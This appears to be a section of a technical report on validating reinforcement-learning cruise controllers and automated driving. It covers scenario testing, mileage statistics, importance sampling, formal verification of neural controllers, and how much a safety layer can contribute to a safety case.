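The team then tested the policy in two scenarios on the same path, one clear and one with a single obstacle in the way. The robot followed the clear path closely and swerved around the obstacle. The team measured path following as the share of waypoints that the robot reached in order. This share fell sharply in the second scenario because avoiding the obstacle required a wide swerve. A requirement based on that share alone would therefore have penalized the robot for behaving safely, which is a fault in the requirement and a matter for validation.

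Both tests took place in the environment where the policy was trained, which uses a simple model of vehicle motion meant for low speeds. When the paper appeared, the team had not finished integrating the policy into the robot's software and had yet to test it in Gazebo, a separate robotics simulator, or on the real robot. For those tests, the design includes safety checks on the policy's commands and an emergency brake for imminent collisions. The results cover one stage of testing and two situations, and the team acknowledges that finding the policy's weaknesses would take many more.

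### Choosing scenarios

Engineers can't test every possible journey, so they select situations that are typical or dangerous. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) contrasts this *scenario-based testing* with relying only on total mileage. Engineers usually describe a scenario at three levels of detail:

| Level | What it contains | Example |
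|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A slower car cuts in |
| Logical | Measurable quantities and their ranges, sometimes with the frequency of each value | Gap of 5 to 60 m, closing speed of 0 to 15 m/s |
| Concrete | One value for each quantity, so that the test can run | Gap of 20 m, closing speed of 10 m/s |

To avoid a car that cuts in and then holds its speed, the car behind must brake at a rate of at least the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. The concrete example needs 2.5 m/s², which is easy. At the same closing speed, a gap of 5 metres would need 10 m/s², more than most cars can deliver, so a collision would reveal little about the policy.

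Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, select test cases in a similar way. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system, in simulation. For the cut-in tests, they extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset and compared the braking each possible test would require with that of human drivers. They left out trivial and impossible cases and sampled the most difficult of the rest most densely. They ran each case three times, because the system's behavior can vary between runs, and counted a collision in any run as a failure.

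Autoware had no collisions in 36 cut-in cases or in 40 cases of following another car. But if the 36 cut-in cases were a random sample, up to 8% of such cut-ins could still lead to a collision, at 95% confidence. The collision rate in ordinary traffic is probably lower, since the sample favoured difficult cases. The system was also far too cautious, overreacting in 81% of the cut-in cases, which a count of collisions would not show.

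*Coverage* measures how much of a logical scenario the tests have sampled. With ten values for each quantity, two quantities give 100 combinations and eight give 100 million. A simulator might run all of them, but a policy can still fail between neighbouring points on this grid. Random sampling avoids a fixed grid. A search that concentrates on near-collisions finds failures faster, but the share of its tests that fail does not estimate how often failures happen on the road.

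A more basic problem is that coverage is measured against a list of scenarios, so a team can reach 100% without knowing what share of real traffic the list represents. Liu and colleagues tested 14 driving skills, chosen to include every type of multi-vehicle collision in local statistics, as well as crashes involving pedestrians. The corresponding crash types made up only 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county, and even within those types, 14 situations are a small sample of what can happen. Hess and colleagues call a road an "open environment", meaning that designers cannot specify in advance everything that might happen there.

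*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) therefore adds a second test, in which the system drives through continuous simulated traffic instead of isolated scenes. In this test, Autoware could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

### Testing the simulator

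Engineers test a simulator by comparing its predictions with measurements that they did not use to build it. They can compare stopping distances to check the vehicle model, and recorded radar signals to check the sensor model. They can then run the same concrete scenario in the simulator and with a real vehicle. R171 requires manufacturers that submit simulation results to show that the simulation agrees with real measurements.

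If the simulator predicts that a car will stop 3 metres behind a target, but the car stops 1.8 to 2.6 metres behind it in ten track runs, the simulator overestimates the gap by up to 1.2 metres. The team should then distrust any simulated pass in a similar stop if the margin is less than about 1.2 metres. The comparison applies only to similar conditions, so ten stops on dry asphalt are almost no evidence of how accurate the simulator is on snow.

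Simulated traffic is harder to check, because it has to reproduce rare mistakes by human drivers. Liu and colleagues compared the crash rate of their simulated drivers with five years of crash data from Michigan. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the real data, and the mix of crash types was close to that in Ann Arbor.

This is a much better check than most simulators receive, but it leaves important gaps. Two errors can cancel out in a total, for example if simulated drivers follow too closely but react too quickly. Liu and colleagues had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights. The crash statistics also describe people driving among other people, so they don't show how drivers would respond to an automated car that brakes more often than they expect.

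If a policy has learned to brake late because the simulated tyres grip slightly too well, tests in the same simulator will wrongly indicate that braking late is safe. A simulator built by an independent team might expose the problem before the track tests do.

### How many miles without a failure?

Driving on real roads avoids the simulator's errors, but takes an enormous distance. If failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is:

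P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below λ, a team has to drive far enough that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives a required distance of n ≈ 3.0/λ.

In 2016, the research organisation RAND applied this calculation to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles. NHTSA's early estimate for 2024 was higher, at 1.20 deaths, which shortens the distance to 250 million miles because a higher death rate is an easier target to beat. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would still need more than 11 years. Less serious events are more common, so they need much less driving:

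| Target to beat | Distance without a single such event |
|---|---|
| 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles | 250 million miles |
| One major collision per 660,164 miles, Tesla's figure for the average US driver | 2 million miles |
| 3.00 crashes of any kind per million miles, the Michigan rate | 1 million miles |

These distances are minimums, and even a system safer than human drivers can easily fail to reach them. A system with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 250 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74% chance. After one death, the team would need about 395 million miles in total to support the same claim.

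For driver assistance, the calculation measures the controller and its supervising driver together. To judge the controller alone, a team has to count the controller's mistakes, including those the driver corrected, as in the earlier target for wrong accelerations.

### When the policy changes

The formula also assumes that λ stays constant, which is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned that changing the planning software would require driving the miles again.

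The earlier evidence is still useful if engineers can show where the two versions differ. They can feed recorded drives to both and list the moments when the commanded accelerations differ by more than, say, 0.5 m/s². If the differences occur only when the car is starting from rest, they can focus testing on those starts. However, this comparison covers only situations that the old policy reached. A new policy that follows the car ahead slightly more closely will soon reach states that are not in the recordings.

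A very large customer fleet can gather new miles quickly. If Tesla's 1.48 million FSD subscribers each drove 500 miles a month with the system on, they would cover 250 million miles in about ten days. But they would drive those miles after the release, when any new fault would already expose customers to risk.

Carmakers also have to revisit the safety argument after each update. Fraunhofer IKS's *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions* advertises consulting on this, along with automatic monitoring of the argument's assumptions while cars are in use, but reports no project results.

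### Making rare events common

Most simulated miles contain nothing dangerous, so a natural way to save time is to make danger more frequent and then correct for it. This technique is called *importance sampling*. If x is everything that happens in one test, P(x) its probability in natural traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic, then:

estimated crash rate = average of [crash(x) × P(x)/q(x)]

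Here crash(x) is 1 if the tested car crashes and 0 otherwise. If a dangerous cut-in happens on one drive in 100,000 and the simulator makes it happen on one in 100, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

It is hard to choose which events to make more frequent when many cars interact for minutes at a time. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses RL to choose them. The learner controls the surrounding cars, which mostly behave like ordinary traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre with a learned probability. The learner's reward depends on how precise the final crash estimate is, so it gets no reward for causing crashes that would almost never happen on a road.

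Ordinary RL fails to learn how to make the tested car crash because nearly all of its experience is uneventful. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers discarded 99.3% of the data, keeping only the steps close to a crash. A learner trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, whereas one trained on all the data made no progress.

In each test of the basic simulation, a modelled automated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. The table compares natural and altered traffic for an estimate accurate to within about 30%.

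| | Natural traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test | 1.58 in 10 million | 3.21 in 1,000 |
| Tests needed | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Total distance | 76 million km | 36,000 km |

The altered traffic needed about 2,100 times fewer tests. Crashes were some 20,000 times more frequent, but their weights varied widely, so each one added less information. In a simulated German roundabout the method was about 2,400 times faster, and across all the experiments Feng and colleagues report speedups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They also tested a real car on two tracks, where it responded to simulated vehicles.

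They call the estimates "unbiased", meaning that the altered traffic gives the same crash rate on average as their simulated natural traffic. Both rates may still differ from the rate on real roads. For example, if the natural traffic model contains too few distracted drivers, the faster test will have the same error. The altered traffic also has to make every kind of crash possible, because the estimate leaves out any kind that it never produces. A kind that it produces too seldom will usually be missing from a limited number of tests.

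When the researchers in the study collected training data with the same policy they were improving, the resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate. They noticed the error because they had also run 234 million tests in natural traffic for comparison. A company would use the accelerated method to avoid running that many tests, so it would need another check, such as repeating the estimate with a differently trained test environment.

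Liu and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2023 study, later applied the approach to Autoware. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. This shows that the method can expose a poor system, but ordinary testing would also reveal a crash rate of one every 330 miles. The 2023 simulations are better evidence for the speed-up, because the car in them crashed very rarely. Confirmation from a separate group, using a different traffic model, would be stronger evidence than either.

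Their physical tests were only a demonstration. A Tesla Model 3 running FSD version 12.5.5, which Tesla has since replaced, passed tests of two skills at several levels of risk. One skill involved another vehicle, and the other involved a vulnerable road user. A Lincoln running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles, and the team concluded that it should do more to reduce risk before a situation became critical.

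### Proving how a neural controller behaves

Testing checks individual drives, whereas *formal verification* can cover every drive that starts within a stated set of conditions. For a neural controller, the verification software has to analyse the network and the vehicle together as a closed loop, because each acceleration changes the gap and speed that the network receives next.

The calculation starts with a region that contains all the permitted starting states. The software calculates bounds on the accelerations the network could choose in that region, moves the region forward by one control step, and repeats. If the region never touches an unsafe state, no drive from those starting states can be unsafe under the model. The calculated region is always somewhat too large, and the excess tends to grow with each step, so a region that touches an unsafe state does not prove that the controller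 is unsafe. Splitting the starting region into smaller pieces gives tighter bounds but takes more computing time.

Adaptive cruise control is one of 12 benchmarks in the annual ARCH competition for such software. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the problem:

| Part of the benchmark | Value |
|---|---|
| Network | Five layers of 20 neurons |
| Inputs | Set speed, chosen time gap, own speed, distance to the front car, relative speed |
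| Output | Commanded acceleration, updated every 0.1 s |
| Starting distance | 79 to 100 m |
| Starting speeds | 30 to 30.2 m/s for the controlled car, 32 to 32.2 m/s for the front car |
| Event | The front car receives a braking command of 2 m/s² |
| Property | For 5 s, distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × own speed |

The network replaces a *model predictive controller*, which plans ahead by optimisation, so the benchmark does not involve an RL policy. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the property. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested their own tool, CLIPPER, and several others on a version in which the car's motion also advances in steps of 0.1 seconds.

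| Tool | Continuous motion (competition) | Motion in steps (Akinwande and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved in 3.2 s | Proved in 60.4 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved in 2.9 s | Inconclusive |
| immrax | Proved in 0.1 s | Proved in 10.0 s |
| JuliaReach | Proved in 0.5 s | Not tested |
| CLIPPER | Did not take part | Proved in 0.5 s |

The times in the two columns are only roughly comparable because they come from different set-ups. Akinwande and colleagues also had to adapt CROWN-Reach and immrax to the stepped version, and they warn that good performance in one version does not necessarily carry over to the other.

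The property is not very demanding. According to the published equations, a controller that held its speed at 30.2 m/s would still be at least 67 metres behind the front car after five seconds, when the property requires about 52 metres. It would violate the property less than two seconds later. A proof over five seconds rules out a network that accelerates unsafely at the start, but it does not show that the network would handle the whole manoeuvre, let alone an emergency stop at 8 m/s².

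Details of the model can change the verification result. In the competition, immrax modeled the network as adjusting its output continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. This did not change the result for cruise control, but for a simple pendulum immrax found a violation where the other three tools proved that the controller was safe. *NNV* (2020), which describes an earlier tool, reports that a neural cruise controller trained on a linear model of the car was safe on that model for some starting speeds of the front car. On a more realistic nonlinear model, it was unsafe in every case checked.

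### How far the proofs scale

The competition's networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and its controllers take at most 12 inputs. A simple cruise controller that works from gaps and speeds fits within these limits, but a network that drives from camera images is far too large. The model of the car's motion also makes verification harder. For a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, CROWN-Reach divided the starting region into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. No tool could fully verify an RL controller for docking a spacecraft because the safety rule is nonlinear, even though Sasaki and colleagues consider the controller and the motion fairly simple. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability the "central obstacle" in this field.

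The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. One benchmark contains two RL controllers of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. The first learned from individual states, as is usual, and the second learned from whole sets of nearby states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. A developer who wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

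*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) comes closer to what a learned cruise controller needs. It verifies safety over unlimited time for networks trained with PPO, the larger of which has four layers of 64 neurons. The method first proves, from the equations of motion, which accelerations are safe in each state. The tool N³V then searches for any state in which the network chooses an acceleration outside that safe set. The proof does not depend on the network, so only the search has to run again after retraining. This avoids much of the difficulty that changing policies create for mileage evidence, as long as the equations still describe the car.

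For the larger network, N³V found whole regions of states in which the chosen acceleration was unsafe. Retraining did not remove them all. The tool certified the retrained network outside the unsafe region that remained, and the paper proposes an emergency braking controller to take over inside it.

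## How much can a safety layer contribute to a safety case?

In a safety case, a safety layer can give very strong support to the claim that no command from the policy can cause a certain kind of crash, as long as the stated assumptions hold. Engineers need other evidence for those assumptions and for hazards the layer was not designed to prevent.

### Risk with and without the layer

Hess and colleagues make the best argument for a safety layer. They express risk for ISO 21448 as a product of four factors, and argue that a layer lowers the third, the chance that a critical event is not controlled, by keeping the car inside a safe set.

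The table applies this to a cruise controller that sometimes accelerates when it should not. All the numbers are invented.

| Factor | Policy and driver | Policy, layer and driver |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong accelerations commanded by the policy | 1 in 500 hours | 1 in 500 hours |
| Chance of a critical event, such as a car close ahead | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the event is not controlled | 10% | 0.1% |
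| Chance of severe harm | 10% | 10% |
| Severe injuries | 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in 100 million hours |

The 0.1% comes from assuming that the layer fails in 1% of critical events and that the driver fails to correct 10% of those. With the layer, the function just meets the earlier target of one severe injury in 100 million hours. Without it, the policy would have to meet the earlier limit of one wrong acceleration in 50,000 hours. Showing this takes about 150,000 hours of faultless driving, compared with 1,500 hours for a rate of one in 500 hours.

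The team must now show that the layer fails in no more than 1% of critical events, which takes about 300 events without a failure. In ordinary driving, a critical event occurs once every 10,000 hours, so 300 would take three million hours. The team therefore has to stage the events or prove that the layer handles them. Staging them is fairly easy because the layer works with any policy, so the team can replace the policy with a program that accelerates at the worst possible moment.

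A team can easily claim too much from this calculation. If it counts only the wrong accelerations that reach the motor, the layer has already lowered the first factor, and the team cannot credit the layer again in the third. Drivers may also fail more than 10% of the time in the cases the layer misses. Heavy spray can hide a car from both the sensors and the driver, and a driver who has relied on the layer for months may react late. If drivers fail in half of these cases, the risk is five times the target.

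The layer also adds a hazard. Suppose it brakes hard for no reason once in 10,000 hours, another vehicle is close behind in 20% of cases, that vehicle hits the car in 5% of those, and 2% of the collisions injure someone severely. Unnecessary braking alone would then cause one severe injury per 50 million hours, which is twice the target rate. Bragg and Habli (2018) warn more generally in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that excessive safety constraints might reduce overall safety.

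Hess and colleagues describe an idealised case in which a safety layer reduces the chance of losing control of an event to zero. This requires complete knowledge of the possible disturbances, accurate measurements and a certified safe set. They expect real layers to reduce the chance but not eliminate it.

### A complex policy and a simple checker

The idea of pairing a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one is much older than its use with neural networks. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture for control systems, which co-author Lui Sha pioneered. The general reason for it, according to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), is that testing alone cannot provide very high confidence, and engineers do not understand the inside of a neural network well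 enough to make up the difference. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards", some conventionally engineered.

ISO 26262 formalizes this as *ASIL decomposition*. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes it as a way to lower the requirements on individual parts through redundancy and diversity. If the hazard of accelerating towards a braking vehicle has ASIL B, a team can assign ASIL B to the safety layer and only quality management to the policy. It could also assign ASIL A to each, but then it would need a way to achieve an ASIL for a neural network, and CARIAD says PAS 8800 does not provide one.

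Decomposition requires each part to meet the safety requirement by itself, so the layer must prevent the dangerous acceleration even if the policy constantly requests full power. The parts must also be sufficiently independent. The policy must not be able to overwrite the layer's memory, use up its processor time or reach the motor by another route, and a single power fault must not disable the layer while leaving the policy in control.

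The ASIL also doesn't show that the layer's assumptions are right. If the designers set the limit on the front car's braking too low, ASIL D software will apply the wrong limit even if the software itself has no faults. ISO 21448 covers this kind of error.

A team has to be precise about what it includes in a safety layer. *Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Driving through Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis by a Bosch engineer (Mirzarazi, 2024), proposes a "safety override layer" with eight features. They include rules that block unsafe actions and a fail-safe strategy for leaving the operational design domain, but also rewards that change with driving conditions and arbitration between two RL policies. The blocking rules and the fail-safe strategy are plausible candidates for an ASIL. A second learned policy is much less so, because two policies trained in the same simulator can learn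 the same mistake.

### Why the failure probabilities do not multiply

Suppose the policy and the safety layer each fail in one dangerous situation in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail together in one such situation in a million. But if both use the same radar, and it misses the vehicle ahead in one situation in 2,000, they fail together at least that often, which is 500 times the rate for independent failures.

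Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, describe a safer calculation for cases where one of the two parts is simple enough that it might have no faults at all:

chance that both fail ≤ chance that the complex part fails × chance that the simple part is not perfect

If engineers are 99% confident that the layer is perfect, the limit is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. This limit is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect layer fails every time the policy does. Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* extends the approach to unwanted interventions and to a type of monitored system proposed for aircraft.

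The formula works best for a simple safety layer, because a team might credibly claim 99% confidence that a few hundred lines of code with a checked proof are perfect. Nobody could credibly claim that for a large neural network. The 99% is still a judgement, and it can cover only the layer's logic and software. No radar is perfect, so the team has to add the probability of sensor failure separately.

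### When both rely on the same sensors

A safety layer that receives the policy's list of detected vehicles can correct a bad decision but not a missed detection, such as the low trailer that the radar overlooks. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards for a self-driving car are difficult to build without using AI to perceive other vehicles. They suggest several levels of guards, in which simpler or different systems check any guard that uses AI.

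Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that gives the safety layer its own detector. The detector uses LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm instead of a neural network. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. It can therefore detect taller obstacles from further away.

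This guarantee implies a maximum speed. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the layer is guaranteed to detect an obstacle 0.7 metres high from 50 metres away. A car that needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 21.7 m/s (78 km/h). Above that speed, the layer is no longer guaranteed to avoid such an obstacle if the policy misses it. A carmaker would have to limit the speed, buy a better sensor or leave low obstacles out of the claim.

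Perception Simplex can only respond with a full stop, which makes the car drive too cautiously. In the newer design, if an action is unsafe, the safety layer sends its limits to the learned system, which then proposes another action. The layer overrides the learned system only if the second action is also unsafe. The safety guarantee still holds because the layer checks both actions.

The newer design also lets the layer use lane positions from a neural network, which safety standards normally prohibit. In cruise control, for example, the vehicle straight ahead on a bend may be in the next lane, and a layer without lane positions will brake for it. Bansal and colleagues set out conditions under which using the lane positions preserves the original guarantee. In the simplest case, neither lane detection nor the policy's obstacle detector depends on the other's output. They may still process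 the same sensor data, so a dirty sensor could affect both.

### What must be verified in the layer

Bansal and colleagues prove in a few lines that their layer always selects a safe action. The proof assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action, that the car starts in a set of states where a safe action is always available to keep it in that set, and that the layer operates within its stated limits. Almost all the work is in showing that these assumptions hold for a real car.

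| Part of the layer | What the team has to show | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle model | The car brakes at least as well as the layer assumes | Track tests with a full load, worn tyres and wet roads |
| Disturbance bound | Vehicles ahead almost never brake harder than the limit | Measurements from ordinary traffic |
| Safe set | Every state in the set has a permitted action that keeps the car inside | A proof, and a second calculation with independent software |
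| Solver timing | An action is ready before every deadline | Worst-case analysis on the car's own computer |
| No safe action | The fallback makes the outcome less severe | Tests with close cut-ins and braking beyond the limit |

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 hard-braking events exceeds a disturbance bound of 8 m/s², a team needs about 30,000 recorded events with none above the bound. If each driver meets hard braking once a month, a fleet of 100,000 cars would record that many in nine days, assuming its sensors measure other cars' braking accurately. The Michigan and Ford simulation used a bound of 1.5 m/s², which an emergency stop would exceed.

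Raising the limit makes the claim easier to support, but the car then has to drive more slowly or keep longer gaps. Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023) reports on a project with the University of York that tries to avoid this by replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of the risk in the present situation. Hitachi planned to use the approach in driverless forklifts. In a car, it would allow shorter gaps when hard braking seems unlikely, but the team would then have to verify the model that estimates the risk instead of a single number.

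Reading the proof is not enough to check the safe set, because the software that computes the set can introduce rounding errors and the version stored in the car may differ from the one the engineers analysed. A useful test is to pick millions of states near the edge of the set, apply the worst permitted disturbance to each, and check that the layer finds an action that keeps the car inside the set. This can expose a mistake in the calculation, but it cannot replace the proof.

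Even rare delays matter for the timing claim. At ten steps per second, a solver that misses its deadline once in 100,000 steps misses it about every 2.8 hours. The layer therefore needs a fallback ready in advance and a separate timer that applies it when the solver is late.

The proof does not cover what the car should do once a cut-in has put it outside the safe set. Full braking may cause a rear-end collision, so the team has to choose a response in its hazard analysis and test that response like any other safety function.

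### The cost of certifying the safe set

Hess and colleagues warn that proving the safe set exists and remains safe can take about as much effort as validating the controller, depending on the number of variables and the uncertainty in the model. A safety layer might therefore save no effort for a single release.

A safety layer becomes more attractive when the policy changes often. Suppose validating each new policy takes 100 units of work without a layer, and certifying the layer takes 100 units once. If the layer reduces the work for each policy to 40 units, one release requires 140 units with the layer and 100 without it, while two releases require 180 with it and 200 without it. If the layer reduces the work only to 90 units per policy, the team breaks even at the tenth release. These numbers are also invented. Hess and colleagues expect layers to reduce testing, but they say nobody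 has yet established by how much, or whether one proof can replace tests of a whole class of similar scenarios.

### What a training record proves

Training without violations shows that the safety layer kept an exploring policy within the layer's limits in the situations that arose during training. On a track, this matters directly for the safety of the people present. In a simulator, it is mainly a test of the layer's software, and quite a good one, because a half-trained policy sends commands that a finished policy might never send.

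A training record without violations is weak evidence about the finished policy. The policy changed throughout training, so most of the record comes from earlier versions. The record also covers little driving. For example, 10,000 training drives of 30 seconds each total 83 hours. Even if those hours were a fair sample of real traffic, a perfect record would show only that violations occur less than once in 28 hours, at 95% confidence.

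Intervention logs record when the policy proposed an unsafe action, what the traffic was doing and how large a correction was needed. Bragg and Habli distinguish *lagging* indicators, such as accidents, from *leading* indicators, which give a warning before anyone is hurt. Interventions can serve as leading indicators. If they double after an update, the company has reason to investigate long before it could detect a change in the crash rate.

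A log helps to estimate the first two factors in the risk product, because together they give the rate of critical events. Suppose 10,000 cars each use the cruise controller for an hour a day. With one critical event in 10,000 hours, the fleet logs about one a day. If no driver has had to brake or crashed in any of these events after 300 days, the team can say with 95% confidence that the layer fails in no more than about 1% of the events it logs.

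When the sensors miss a trailer, the safety layer does not intervene and the log stays empty, so a low intervention count can mean either that the policy is good or that the layer fails to detect danger. The team has to compare the log with collisions and with occasions when the driver braked. *CUBICS* (2026) identifies a related weakness of monitors in general, which usually report whether a constraint was violated but give no measure of confidence in the probability of failure. Monitors also seldom account for how often each driving context occurs, and it may be uncertain whether the car is in a given context.

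Neither kind of record covers the complete function that customers will use, which consists of the final policy, the layer, real sensors, a particular car and a driver. A policy that relies on its layer, like the Munich lane-change policies, should not keep driving when the layer is unavailable. The function then has to alert the driver and switch off in a controlled way, and the team needs evidence that drivers can take over in time.

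### Assurance methods written for RL

Bragg and Habli proposed an early safety argument specifically for RL. Its three claims are that the system is safe in its present configuration, that it can change its behaviour safely as it learns, and that it can otherwise move safely to a fail-safe state. Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for each claim to later work. For a cruise controller with a fixed policy, the change in behaviour happens when the company installs an update. The fail-safe state is harder to define, since stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous and handing control to the driver takes several seconds.

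The most detailed method is Imrie and colleagues' adaptation of York's AMLAS for RL. It has six stages, from defining the scope and setting requirements to verifying the policy and integrating it into the complete system. Each stage produces part of the written argument, and if a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one.

During integration, the team keeps a log of erroneous behaviour. For RL, the log has to include sequences of states, because a dangerous situation may result from a decision made several seconds earlier. If the team can identify from the log which action led to a fault, it might add a shield that replaces that action with a predefined safe one. Imrie and colleagues mention this only as an option and do not explain how to verify the shield. A team that intends to use a safety layer should include it in the scope from the start, because it changes what the policy has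 to achieve.

Other work covers parts of this gap. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, provides argument templates, including one for a safety monitor in a system with a machine learning component. Imrie and colleagues also cite a complete safety case for an RL component on the Quanser QCar, a small research vehicle. That safety case applies three AMLAS stages to an existing component, whereas the RL version of AMLAS is meant to guide development from the beginning.

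Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* reports a trial with a learned motion planner for a simulated robot arm that works near a person. The team listed the risks from the AI, chose a protective measure for each and combined the measures into an "AI Safety Envelope". In 10,000 test scenarios, every measure made the robot safer, and the combination worked better than any one alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the robot would have finished safely without it. Fraunhofer IKS calls the lost productivity acceptable but gives no rates. The trial therefore supports using several kinds of protection, but it doesn't show how safe the resulting system was.

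### A short safety case for cruise control

Suppose the top claim is that a learned cruise controller with a safety layer poses no unreasonable risk on motorways while a driver supervises it. The table breaks this into smaller claims. "Layer" marks claims that the layer's design and proof support, and "neither" marks claims that no available evidence can establish.

| Claim | Supported by | Evidence or reason |
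|---|---|---|
| The car will not hit the vehicle ahead, whatever the policy commands, if measurements are accurate and that vehicle brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Layer | Proof of the safe set, with tests using deliberately bad commands |
| Vehicles ahead very rarely brake harder than 8 m/s² | Other evidence | Fleet measurements |
| The car brakes as well as the layer assumes | Other evidence | Track tests and maintenance limits |
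| The sensors detect vehicles ahead and measure them accurately enough | Other evidence | Sensor tests, including low trailers and heavy rain |
| The policy cannot bypass or disable the layer | Other evidence | ISO 26262 analysis and fault tests |
| Unnecessary hard braking is acceptably rare | Other evidence | Road tests and intervention logs |
| The car does not amplify braking in a line of traffic | Other evidence | Simulation and track tests of the complete function |
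| Drivers usually correct what the layer misses | Other evidence | Studies with ordinary drivers |
| This driver is paying attention when the layer fails | Neither | Monitoring sees eyes and hands, not attention |
| The team has found every dangerous situation | Neither | Analysis and testing cannot show that none remain |

The safety layer directly supports only one of the ten claims, but that claim is the hardest to support by testing, because it covers every command that any policy could send. The proof of this claim cannot be relied on for the real car and road unless the team can also support the next three claims.

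A safety case is still possible despite the two claims marked "neither", because the standards require acceptable risk rather than certainty. The team can account for inattentive drivers in the risk product and keep looking for unknown situations after the car goes on sale.

The table also shows what a team must repeat after a change. If it retrains the policy, the first five claims can stand as long as the layer, the car and the sensors stay the same, but the claims about unnecessary braking, the effect on following traffic and the driver's role all need new evidence. If it fits the same function to a heavier car with different brakes, it has to verify the layer again from the start.
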